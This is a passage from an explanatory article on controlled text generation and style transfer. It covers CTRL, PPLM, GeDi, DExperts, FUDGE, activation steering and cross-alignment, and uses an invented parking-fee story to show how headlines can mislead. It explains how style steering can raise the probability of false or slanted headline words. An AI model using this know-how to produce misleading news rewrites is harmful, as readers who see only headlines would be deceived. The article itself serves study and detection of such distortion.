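# Controlled text generation and style transfer as means of producing misleading headlines and rewritten news

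## What are controlled generation, style transfer and misleading headlines?

Controlled text generation is a set of methods for making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a cheerful tone, a formal register or a political slant. Style transfer rewrites an existing text to change one such property while keeping the rest the same. Researchers mostly have ordinary uses in mind, such as keeping a chatbot's tone suitable, putting technical articles into simpler words, and keeping abuse out of a model's output. News headlines are riskier to rewrite because they are short, many people read nothing else, and changing one or two words can give those readers a false idea of the article.

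### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

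P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far is "Parking fees". A model might give "rise" a probability of 0.30 as the next word, "fall" 0.10 and "soar" 0.04 (the numbers are invented). Controlled generation adds a condition C, so the probability at each step becomes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C). If C is an alarmed tone, "soar" should become more likely and "rise" less likely.

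Neither version has a term for truth. If the preceding tokens include a news article, the article will affect the probabilities, and a good model will mostly keep to it, but a condition on tone doesn't constrain accuracy. Liang and colleagues treat control as a dimension separate from a model's knowledge and note that sentiment control does not require the model to prioritize factual accuracy.

An attribute is the property that a method tries to set. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) treats an attribute as something a classifier can measure by scoring a finished text from 0 to 1 for how well it satisfies the attribute. This definition is convenient but rather loose, since anything with enough labelled examples can become an attribute. It also creates a practical difficulty, because the classifier scores complete texts but the model has to choose each token before the rest of the text exists.

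### Rewriting a text that already exists

Style transfer relies on a distinction between content, what a text conveys, and style, how it conveys it. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, define the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given an original text t and a desired attribute s. Their example turns the formal "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?"

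Style transfer differs from controlled generation in that it starts from an original text t. Asking a model for an alarmed headline about parking constrains little besides the style of the output, whereas asking it to make an existing headline sound alarmed also requires the content to stay similar, "for some definition of 'similar'", as Troiano and colleagues put it. A rewrite therefore has to show the new attribute, keep the content and read as if a person wrote it. These requirements conflict. Rewrites that preserve meaning tend to change the style only slightly, and large changes of style tend to make the text less readable.

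Formality fits this scheme fairly well. The field also counts sentiment as a style, but it fits much less well, because making an unfavourable sentence favourable often means changing the events it describes.

Rewriting is easiest to learn from parallel data, in which every sentence in one style has a counterpart with the same content in another. A few such collections exist, such as Shakespeare's lines with modern English equivalents, but people have little reason to write them in bulk. Non-parallel data is much easier to find. *Text Style Transfer* (2020) defines it as texts with different attributes and no information about which sentences correspond. Ten thousand headlines from a restrained newspaper and ten thousand from a tabloid would qualify, even if no story appears in both.

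Methods that learn from non-parallel data often use autoencoders and discriminators. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses a sentence into a list of numbers called its latent representation, and a decoder, which reconstructs the sentence from that list. In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) supply the style separately, as a label, so that the latent representation should hold only the content. Decoding the same numbers with the other label then gives a rewrite. A discriminator is a classifier whose output is used to train another network. For example, it might estimate whether a sentence is a real tabloid headline or a converted one, while the rewriter is trained to produce headlines that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. Cross-alignment uses discriminators in this way to make the rewrites,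 as a group, match real sentences in the target style. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that style and content interact in subtle ways and can be separated only approximately, even with parallel data.

### How a headline can misrepresent its article

The examples from here on use an invented article about a town council that votes to raise parking fees by 2%, or 4p on a £2 ticket, and to make parking free on Sundays. Here are six headlines for the article.

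| Headline | Type | What someone who reads only the headline may believe |
|---|---|---|
| Council raises parking fees 2%, makes Sundays free | Accurate | What the council decided |
| Council slashes parking fees | Contradiction | Parking is now much cheaper |
| Drivers hammered by soaring parking fees | Exaggeration | The rise is large and painful |
| Council raises parking fees | Omission | Parking costs more every day, by some unknown amount |
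| Drivers forced to pay 2% more, with only Sundays free | Slanted framing | The decision is a burden on drivers |
| You'll never guess what the council did to parking | Withholding | Nothing definite |

*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. There is no agreed list of the ways a message can mislead. The table shows the five types that matter most when comparing a headline with its own article. *RCMN* also lists misattribution and authentic material in the wrong context, and *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) counts 38 types of sentence-level bias.

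**Contradiction** is the plainest way for a headline to mislead. The council raised the parking fee, but the headline reports a cut. The Sunday fee did fall, to zero, but drivers pay more on Monday. Researchers use the wider term "incongruent headline" for one whose claim is unrelated to, or different from, the content of the article. *Incongruent Headlines* (Chesney, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) argues that contradiction is too strong a test for incongruence, because a headline can misrepresent an article without contradicting it.

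**Exaggeration** can come from very small edits. Chesney and colleagues discuss a headline in the British *Express*: "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer". In the article, a scientist called outdoor air pollution "a leading environmental cause of cancer deaths". The headline dropped "environmental", which removed the limit on the comparison, and "a", which let readers supply "the". It also left out smoking, which the article described as having a much bigger effect. Respectable outlets do this too. In 2017, Volvo announced that every car it launched from 2019 would have an electric motor. Many of those cars would still have a petrol or diesel engine as well, but a Swedish daily reported in its headline that Volvo would make only electric cars.

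**Omission** is harder to catch because every word can be true. "Council raises parking fees" is the accurate headline with its second half cut off. It suggests that drivers will pay more, but a driver who parks for the same hours every day, and who used to pay the same rate on Sundays, will now pay about 13% less per week. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022), a study of automatic summaries, points out that text copied directly from a source can still change the source's meaning.

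In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of case in news previews, the paired image and headline that people see on social media. Missing background or conditions accounted for 67% of the misleading previews in their test set. They built the set to contain misleading omissions, so the figure shows what kind of information tends to be left out, not how many misleading headlines in general mislead by omission.

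People also disagree about where omission starts to mislead. Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024) cite the headline "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer" in *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs)*, where the article was about the risk from any very hot drink. Their three annotators judged 60 headlines alongside the articles. They all agreed that 18 were misleading and 23 were not, but split on the other 19. Any score for detecting misleading headlines therefore depends a good deal on whose judgment counts as correct.

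**Slanted framing** keeps the facts but changes how they look. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, distinguish equivalence framing, which rewords the same information, from emphasis framing, which makes some aspects more prominent. "Forced to pay" and "only Sundays" do a little of both. Zhou and Zhang coded 63,926 Chinese headlines from 2026 on a five-level scale of framing strength. The top two levels, which cover suspense, threat and manipulation on several dimensions at once, accounted for 6.8% of headlines from the state agency Xinhua and 17.2% from the regional site Jingchu Net. Among health headlines, the share was 25.2%. In a small companion study, 20 people rated headlines for 30 real events. Changing a neutral verb to a negative one raised the misleadingness rating by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, so readers do notice framing,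 at least when asked to look. Whether framing alone makes a headline misleading is a matter of degree, and slanted framing is the least settled of the five types.

Clickbait works by **withholding**. It leaves out the point of the story, or inflates it, to win a click. *BaitWatcher* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes clickbait, which is a property of the headline alone, from incongruence, which is a relation between headline and body text. Its example of a headline that is both is "You Wouldn't Believe What Happens If You Do Yoga", placed above an advertisement for a yoga course. A clickbait headline can do little harm if the article delivers what the headline promised. Zhou and Zhang cite a large survey experiment from 2020 in which clickbait did not measurably increase polarization, distrust or false recall.

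Misleading headlines matter more because people often don't read the article. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study of social media in which users hadn't clicked on more than 75% of the links they shared. Reading the article only partly helps. Chesney and colleagues point to experiments from 2014 in which the first impression from a headline tended to persist even after people read the full article.

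### Machine-written, false, or a poor fit?

Discussions of AI and news tend to conflate three questions: whether a machine wrote the text, whether the text is false, and whether the headline matches its article. The parking story shows that the answer to any one of these can be yes while the answer to the other two is no.

| Case | Did a machine write the headline? | Is the headline false? | Does it fit the article? |
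|---|---|---|---|
| A program writes "Council raises parking fees" | Yes | No | No |
| An editor writes "Council slashes parking fees" | No | Yes | No |
| An editor writes "Council raises parking fees 2%, makes Sundays free" | No | No | Yes |
| A hoaxer invents a story about a 20% rise and calls it "Council raises parking fees 20%" | No | Yes | Yes |

Software that compares headlines with articles would miss the hoax in the last row, because a false headline passes the comparison when the article is equally false. A true headline can also fail the comparison. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021) sets out two terms that research on automatic summaries uses for this distinction. A faithful summary contains nothing from outside its source, while a factual one may add outside information as long as it is correct. If the parking fee had last gone up in 2019, a headline that mentioned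 2019 would be factual but unfaithful to an article that didn't include the date.

Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text also doesn't establish whether it is true. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, a study of posts about disasters, observe that a person can spread a false rumour, an AI system can accurately restate an official warning, and a real victim may use a language model to fix the grammar of a call for help. A filter that rejected all machine-written text would block the warning and perhaps the victim's message, but let the rumour through. Experiments that ask people only whether a text is "real or fake" also confuse authorship with truth, because they count a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, avoided this by giving participants separate sliders for who wrote a news item and whether it was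 legitimate.

Software that can recognize machine-written text may still be poor at recognizing false text. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* by retraining Grover, a detector of machine-written news, for both tasks. It distinguished machine text from human text with 83% to 95% accuracy, even when an article contained only one machine-written sentence. It was far less accurate at distinguishing true from false, reaching 71% on machine-written additions to CNN articles, where always guessing the more common label would have scored 51%. It reached 53%, which is close to guessing, on *New York Times* articles in which the researchers had removed one "not" or "no" and inserted another.

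Their explanation is that people's style shifts when they lie, while a language model's style is the same whether the sentence is true or false. Models have changed greatly since 2019, but this reasoning does not depend on how good they are. Information from outside the text did help. One volunteer, who judged the CNN additions from the text alone, scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Another, who could look things up, scored 0.84. Two volunteers are a small sample, but the difference is in the direction one would expect, since a reader cannot tell from the wording of "Council slashes parking fees" what the council did.

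## How is a language model steered towards a chosen kind of text?

An unsteered model continues "Council" with whatever its training makes probable. Getting an alarmed headline requires adding the condition C to the calculation. It can be added through the training text, the numbers inside the network, the output probabilities, or a written instruction. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers worked mostly on the first three, with models that were tiny by today's standards. Those systems are now obsolete as writing tools, but their arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand, and current methods still use much of it.

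### An attribute code in an autoencoder

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, started from a variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder compresses each sentence into a vector and can reconstruct the sentence from it, but a random vector usually decodes to gibberish because training covers only the vectors of real sentences, which have large gaps between them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder turns each sentence into a small cloud of possible vectors, and training pulls all the clouds towards one bell-shaped distribution. This closes most of the gaps, so a vector drawn at random from that distribution usually decodes to something like a sentence.

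Hu and colleagues gave the decoder, which they call the generator, two inputs, z and c. The code z is an ordinary latent representation whose numbers have no assigned meanings. The code c has one labelled slot per attribute, such as sentiment, which can be positive or negative. Ideally, switching the sentiment slot while keeping z fixed changes only the sentiment.

An autoencoder's usual training doesn't guarantee that c will have this effect. Hu and colleagues therefore added a discriminator for each attribute. It estimates that attribute in a generated sentence, and training penalizes the generator when the estimate differs from c.

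Such a penalty is awkward to apply to text. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Because words are discrete, raising the probability of "dull" from 0.50 to 0.51 normally doesn't change the chosen word. The discriminator's output then stays the same, so the gradient is zero and the network can't learn from it.

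The solution was to skip choosing a word during this part of training. If the generator gives "dull" a probability of 0.6 and "lively" 0.4, the discriminator receives a blend of 60% of the vector for "dull" and 40% of the vector for "lively". A slight change in the probabilities then produces a slight change in the discriminator's output. As training proceeds, a setting called the temperature falls, which pushes the larger probability towards 1 and brings each blend closer to the vector for a single word.

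Switching c could still change more than the intended attribute. If the positive reviews in the training data mostly praise the acting and the negative ones mostly complain about the plot, switching to "positive" may also change the subject from the plot to the acting. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues ran the encoder on each generated sentence and penalized the generator if the encoder couldn't recover the original z. This penalty, which they call the independency constraint, forces whatever c doesn't cover to stay in z.

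The generator's objective, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, adds these pressures together:

L_G = L_VAE + λ_c · L_Attr,c + λ_z · L_Attr,z

- **L_VAE = KL(q_E(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − E[log p_G(x|z, c)]** is the autoencoder's own loss. The KL part measures how far the encoder's cloud for a real sentence x lies from the bell curve p(z). The rest is large when the generator reconstructs x badly.
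- **L_Attr,c = −E[log q_D(c | G̃(z, c))]** is large when the discriminator fails to find the requested attribute in G̃(z, c), the blended sentence.
- **L_Attr,z = −E[log q_E(z | G̃(z, c))]** is large when the encoder fails to recover z from the blended sentence.

E stands for an average, and the two λs weight the added penalties. Training alternates between the generator and the discriminators, which learn from labelled examples and the generator's sentences. Each discriminator needs labels only for its own attribute, so the labels for sentiment and verb tense can come from different datasets.

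Hu and colleagues trained the model on about 1.4 million sentences from film reviews, none longer than 15 words. They compared it with an earlier variational autoencoder that had no discriminators. They generated 30,000 sentences with each model and checked the sentiment with a separate classifier that was about 90% accurate. With 2,837 labelled sentences, the new model produced the requested sentiment 85.1% of the time, against 82.2% for the older one. With 250 labelled sentences the figures were 70.7% and 67.9%, and with only a list of 2,700 labelled words they were 70.1% and 66.0%. The gains are small, and the more useful result is probably that a word list was enough to get well above the 50% expected by chance.

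The evidence for the independency constraint is a set of sample outputs rather than measurements. With the constraint, switching the sentiment code turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." Without it, "the acting is bad." became "the movie is so much fun.", which no longer mentions the acting. Even the successful pair makes opposite claims about the film. Some outputs failed more obviously, such as the ungrammatical "he is a horrible actor 's most part".

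If z comes from an existing sentence, the generator rewrites that sentence, and Shen and colleagues used human judges to compare its rewrites with those of cross-alignment. *Control, Generate, Augment* (Russo, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2020) later simplified the design with a single discriminator that learns to predict all the attributes from z. The encoder learns to make it fail, so the generator has to take the attributes from the separate code. Trained on restaurant reviews, the model matched the requested sentiment in 91.1% of sentences and the requested tense in 96.6%, according to automatic checks. Two annotators found sentiment, tense and grammatical number all correct in 97 of 120 sentences, but judged only 79 to be coherent English.

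### Control codes in the training text

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) steered a language model without separate discriminators. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on 140 gigabytes of text. Every training passage began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. The model learned p(x|c), the probability of text x given code c, by predicting each token from the code and the tokens before it. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a stabbing with the Horror code and produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" with the Reviews code.

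Web addresses could also serve as codes, because many training passages began with the address they came from. Keskar and colleagues made up addresses for CNN stories about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The 2007 address produced a story about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, the 2014 address one about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and the 2018 address one about Donald Trump and Theresa May. The 2007 story included a statement by Blair on Iraq. The meeting and the statement were fictitious, and Blair had left office nearly three months before the date in the address.

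A publisher's name therefore worked much like an attribute, and it also steered the text towards the publisher's usual subjects. When a web address contained the words "star spotted", the model wrote an astronomy story if the address was CNN's and a story about the actor Winona Ryder if it was an entertainment site's. Keskar and colleagues state that the model does not distinguish between true and false associations when it learns them.

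Another drawback of control codes is that developers have to choose them before training. CTRL took about two weeks to train on 256 processor cores, so repeating the process just to add a code such as "alarmed" would be impractical.

### Pushing the hidden states

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) made it possible to add an attribute to the text of an already trained model. The method, known as PPLM, left unchanged all 345 million parameters of the version of GPT-2 it used, an OpenAI model from the same year. The researchers trained only a small classifier, with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, to recognize the attribute from GPT-2's internal numbers. For topics, a list of words was enough, and no classifier was needed.

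While it writes, a language model keeps a store of hidden states, the numbers it has computed from the text so far. PPLM changes this store, H, before each new token. It runs the model forward, asks the classifier how probable the attribute a now looks, and works backwards to find which changes to H would raise that probability. Then it takes a small step in that direction:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

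Here ∇ is the gradient, α sets the size of the step, and the denominator limits the effect of very large gradients. After several steps, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the altered store, and the software picks a token. The procedure then repeats for the next token. On its own, this would soon produce text that scores well on the classifier but makes no sense to people, so PPLM also penalizes large departures from the original model's predictions and mixes the original probabilities with the new ones.

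Human judges found the requested sentiment in 19.3% of ordinary GPT-2 passages. Changing the model's hidden states raised this to 39.6%. Generating several ordinary passages and keeping the one a classifier scored highest for that sentiment did about as well, at 41.5%. Combining the two methods raised the share to 73.7%, but fluency fell from 3.54 to 3.29 on a five-point scale.

Changing the tone of a text can also introduce false claims. In one sample, a model asked to continue "The potato" negatively wrote that potatoes "can cause you to have a terrible immune system" and can even kill you. The classifier had learned from film reviews to recognise negative text, which includes false health warnings.

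### Guided decoding

PPLM was slow because every token required several forward and backward passes through the model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured PPLM at 3.1 seconds per token on a larger GPT-2, against 0.06 seconds for the same model without control. Their own method, GeDi, took 0.095 seconds. It is a form of guided decoding, which changes only the model's output probabilities and not its hidden states.

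GeDi steers a large language model with a smaller one trained with control codes, as CTRL was. At each step the small model predicts the next token twice, once with the code for the wanted attribute and once with the code for its opposite. Suppose it gives "slashes" a probability of 0.3 as the first word of a sensational headline and 0.1 as the first word of a sober one. If the two styles are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a headline beginning with "slashes" is sensational is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The same two predictions are enough to score every word in the vocabulary. GeDi then multiplies the large model's probability for each word by that word's score, usually raised to a power to strengthen the effect.

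Comparing opposites also helps keep the guiding model's usual subject matter out of the text. When Krause and colleagues let a model trained on film reviews write directly, it tended to turn everything into a film review. The same model could change the tone of other kinds of text when it guided GPT-2, because words typical of all film reviews are about equally probable under both codes, so their probabilities cancel out.

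Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small models: an expert trained on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert trained on text with the unwanted one. Their rule is

new P(word) ∝ P(word) · [P⁺(word) / P⁻(word)]^α

where P comes from the large model, P⁺ from the expert, P⁻ from the anti-expert, and ∝ means "proportional to". With α = 1, a word that the expert finds three times as probable as the anti-expert does gets three times its original weight, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. About 4,000 film reviews of each kind were enough to train a sentiment pair.

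Liu and colleagues also compared the methods. They used each method to write positive continuations of neutral openings and of openings that GPT-2 by itself always continued negatively. They judged the results with a sentiment classifier.

| Method | Positive after neutral openings | Positive after negative openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142 |
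| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 44 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 46 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a high value suggests awkward writing. PPLM did much worse here than in its original evaluation, though the prompts and judges were different. Even DExperts failed to reverse the tone of most negative openings. All the methods made the text less natural than GPT-2's own, but the methods that controlled it best did not always make it the least natural.

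### FUDGE and Bayes' rule

A method that steers a model word by word has to account for attributes that belong to the finished text. *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) does this with a classifier that estimates, from the beginning of a text, whether the finished text will have the attribute. To train it, Yang and Klein took labelled texts, cut each one off after its first token, its second token and so on, and gave every fragment the label of the complete text.

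The rule for using this classifier follows from Bayes' rule. Call the text so far h, a candidate next word w, and the attribute a. Then

P(w | h, a) = P(w | h) · P(a | h, w) / P(a | h)

On the left is the probability wanted, that of the next word given that the finished text has the attribute. P(w | h) is what the language model already provides. P(a | h, w) is the classifier's estimate for the text with w added. The denominator P(a | h) is the same for every candidate word, so it can't affect their order and serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1. That leaves

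P(w | h, a) ∝ P(w | h) · P(a | h, w)

Suppose a model is writing a headline for the parking story, and the attribute is a sensational style. It has written "Council" so far and has only three possible next words.

| Next word | Base probability | Classifier's estimate | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adjusts | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| raises | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
| slashes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.375 |

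The products add up to 0.24, and dividing each by 0.24 gives the last column. "Slashes" was the least probable word and is now level with "raises", although the council did not slash the fee. The classifier is working correctly, because it scores style and "Council slashes" is a promising start for a sensational headline. Only the base probability, which depends on the article if the model has been given one, counts against the false word. Stronger control weakens that protection. For example, squaring the classifier's estimates, so that they count twice, increases the probability of "slashes" to 0.71.

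The same method can steer a model away from false headlines. FUDGE can combine several classifiers by multiplying their estimates, provided the attributes are roughly independent. Suppose a second classifier estimates whether the finished headline will agree with the article, and gives "adjusts" and "raises" 0.9 and "slashes" 0.05. The new probabilities are 0.39, 0.58 and 0.03, so the model is unlikely to choose the false word. This requires a classifier that can recognize falsehood, which is much harder to build than one for style. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) applies FUDGE to headlines and uses a clickbait score to limit clickbait.

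Looking ahead gave FUDGE an advantage in tasks that need planning. In one test, it had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line of the right metre, rhyme and ending. It succeeded 44% of the time, against 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task and zero for PPLM. To rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" in the right place. FUDGE considers only the 200 most probable words at each step to save time. Its classifier gives only an estimate, so the text is not guaranteed to have the chosen attribute.

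Yang and Klein also used FUDGE to make translations from Spanish more formal. A classifier's average formality score rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, stayed at about 22. When they passed the translations through a separate style-transfer model instead, formality reached 0.97 but BLEU fell to 9.6. They attribute the loss of meaning to the style-transfer model fitting its own training data too closely.

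### Instructions in current models

Users usually control a current model by telling it what they want. An instruction such as "make this more formal" works like a CTRL code in ordinary language. It becomes part of the preceding text and changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Developers train models to follow such instructions on large numbers of requests with suitable answers. Nobody has to choose the attributes in advance, and a user needs neither a classifier nor access to the model's probabilities.

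Instructions to a language model do not act on one attribute of a text at a time. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and film synopses. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so every text became a point in a four-dimensional space. Each of the 2,048 requests in the main test specified a target point by asking for changes in three of the attributes, for instance to make the text slightly more formal and much shorter.

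The distance between the target and the rewrite is the steering error. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the largest model in the main comparison, the median error was 0.452, and choosing levels at random would have given 0.770. Chang and colleagues divide the error into two parts. One is miscalibration, or going too far or not far enough in the requested direction. The other is side effects, changes at right angles to the request, which they express as a share of the total movement:

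side effects = sideways movement / total movement

A rewrite that moves 0.3 in the requested direction and 0.3 sideways moves about 0.42 in total, which gives a ratio of 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71. The median for Llama 3.3 was 0.718, so a typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested way. An editor who asks for a more formal version of the parking story might get one that is also longer and harder to read.

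Better wording of the request didn't solve this, even when Chang and colleagues told the model to change nothing else. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target helped, so the models can produce well-aimed rewrites, but not reliably. Newer and larger models had barely lower steering error, but the tests only went up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. Those are well behind the models of late 2026, so the tests don't establish how current models would do. The four measures also don't cover factual accuracy, so a rewrite could hit its target exactly and still get the parking fee wrong.

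### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller collection of chosen text, so that the desired attribute becomes part of its normal behaviour. LoRA, a common version that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The chosen examples always differ from other text in more than the desired attribute, and the model can learn those other differences too. The film-review model in the GeDi experiments learned to write film reviews as well as to sound positive, and a model fine-tuned on tabloid headlines would presumably pick up the tabloids' favourite subjects along with their tone.

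A different kind of fine-tuning uses rewards instead of examples. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite text, giving higher rewards for smaller steering errors. On a simpler task with only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, the model rivalled the method of generating 128 rewrites and keeping the best. Side effects decreased but did not go away, even though the reward penalized them directly.

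### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes text. It resembles PPLM, but instead of computing a new push for every token it adds the same one each time. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, ran comments labelled by emotion through a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and averaged the activations for each emotion. The vector for a target emotion t in one layer is

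v(t) = mean activation for t − mean activation for the other emotions

As the model writes, each activation a becomes a + λ·v(t), where λ sets the strength of the steering. The subtraction cancels whatever all the comments share, so it does roughly what the anti-expert does in DExperts.

Most studies of activation steering had relied on classifiers to judge the output, but Diallo and colleagues asked 190 people to rate the emotions in the steered texts from 0 to 7. Between no steering and the strongest steering they tested, the average rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. Anger, sadness and joy rose less. Surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18, so the model seems to have had no usable direction for it, or at least this method didn't find one. Steering towards one emotion could also raise another. According to the automatic classifier, steering towards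 anger raised disgust more than anger. Stronger steering made the texts harder to understand, and beyond the tested range they often became incoherent.

Steering towards a style with several components is harder still. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, tried to capture a particular author's style by computing a separate direction for each aspect of it. The directions shared a common core but conflicted outside it, where much of the individual style lay. Adding the directions together worked badly, but a merging method that accounts for the conflicts did better.

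*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions, fine-tuning and activation steering on the same tasks. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, had to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to ordinary requests. Instructions gave the best results, followed by fine-tuning. Most methods that act on the activations did much worse, including sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break activations down into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select the features, and steering with sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark.

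This ranking covers small models and mostly topics, so it may not hold for tone. It does fit the common practice of simply telling a model what to write. In AxBench, another language model scored each answer on whether it contained the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was, with up to two points for each. A zero on any of the three made the total zero. Accuracy earned no points, so a fluent and relevant answer about the bridge could get full marks even if it gave the wrong opening date.

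## How does cross-alignment learn to change style without paired examples?

Hu and colleagues used a classifier to check each generated sentence for the requested attribute. Shen and colleagues assumed only that they had two collections of sentences in different styles, and that both covered the same subjects in the same proportions. If so, rewriting the whole first collection well should produce something that looks like the second. Cross-alignment trains a network until a discriminator can't tell the rewritten sentences from those in the second collection. The network is tiny by current standards, but Shen and colleagues stated their assumptions clearly enough to show where the method can fail.

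### Finding pairs that nobody has seen

Shen and colleagues treat every sentence as generated from a style y, drawn from a distribution p(y), and a content z, drawn from p(z) independently of the style. Together, y and z determine the probability p(x | y, z) of each possible sentence x. All the sentences in one collection have the style y₁, and all those in the other have y₂.

A rewriter has to know which sentences belong together across the two styles. That information is in the joint distribution, the probability that the same content would come out as x₁ in the first style and as x₂ in the second:

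p(x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂) = ∫ p(z) · p(x₁ | y₁, z) · p(x₂ | y₂, z) dz

The integral adds up how likely each possible content is to lead to that pair of sentences. But the collections contain no pairs, so they show only the two marginal distributions, which describe how often each sentence occurs within its own style.

Headlines can sometimes be matched across styles by how often they appear. Suppose a sober newspaper prints only two headlines about parking, "Fees rise" and "Fees fall", and a tabloid prints only "Misery for drivers" and "Joy for drivers". If fees rise in 70% of the stories, "Fees rise" and "Misery for drivers" each make up 70% of their collections, so they can be paired by frequency. If rises and falls are equally common, all four headlines have a frequency of 50%, and the collections fit the correct pairing no better than the reverse one, which matches "Fees rise" with "Joy for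 drivers".

Proposition 1 in the paper states this as the condition that one can recover the joint distribution from the marginals only if any two different styles would produce different distributions of sentences. A tabloid that greeted every rise with joy would have a different style from the one above, but in the 50% case it would print exactly the same mix of headlines, so the condition fails. In the 70% case, "Joy for drivers" would become the more common headline, so one could tell the two styles apart from the data.

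### Why the content has to be irregular

An autoencoder stores content as a vector, or list of numbers, so Shen and colleagues worked out what the condition means for vectors. They modeled a style as a matrix A and a vector b, which turn a content vector z into x = Az + b + ε. A can stretch and rotate z, b shifts the result, and ε is random noise.

Suppose z has a standard Gaussian distribution, N(0, I). In two dimensions this is a round cloud of points, densest at the centre. Rotating the cloud moves the individual points but leaves the distribution unchanged, because Az has covariance A·I·Aᵀ, which equals I for every rotation matrix A. So we couldn't tell from any amount of data whether the second style rotates the content, or by how much. A rewriter that used the wrong rotation would match sentences with the wrong partners.

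A mixture of several Gaussians can remove the ambiguity. If the data form a large cloud stretched horizontally, with a small round cloud above its right-hand end, any rotation or reflection would tilt the large cloud or move the small one, so the change would be visible in the data. According to Lemma 1 in the paper, two components with different covariances are enough to identify every invertible style of this kind. That claim is slightly too strong, because two round clouds of different sizes with the same centre still look the same after any rotation. The components have to differ enough to leave no such symmetry. The lemma also covers only stretching, rotating and shifting, while a neural network can rearrange points in far more complicated ways.

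Shen and colleagues concluded that the content vector should carry most of a sentence's complexity and that style should have a fairly simple effect. They therefore avoided the variational autoencoder that Hu and colleagues had used, because its training pulls the latent vectors towards a single round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

### Why an ordinary autoencoder only copies

The model has an encoder E and a generator G, both recurrent networks. A recurrent network handles one word at a time and updates its hidden state after each. The encoder reads a sentence x with its style label y, and its last hidden state becomes the content vector z. The generator starts from y and z and writes a sentence. The two networks first have to reproduce each sentence under its own label:

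L_rec = average of −log p_G(x₁ | y₁, z₁) + average of −log p_G(x₂ | y₂, z₂)

This loss is small when the generator gives each real sentence a high probability, but a model with a small loss may still fail to change a sentence's style. In *Language Style Transfer*, Shen's slides on the method, the model copies the review "excellent chinese food and superb service" when the label changes to negative. The encoder can store positive sentences in one region of the latent space and negative ones in another. The vector then contains the style, so the generator can ignore the label and still reach a loss of zero.

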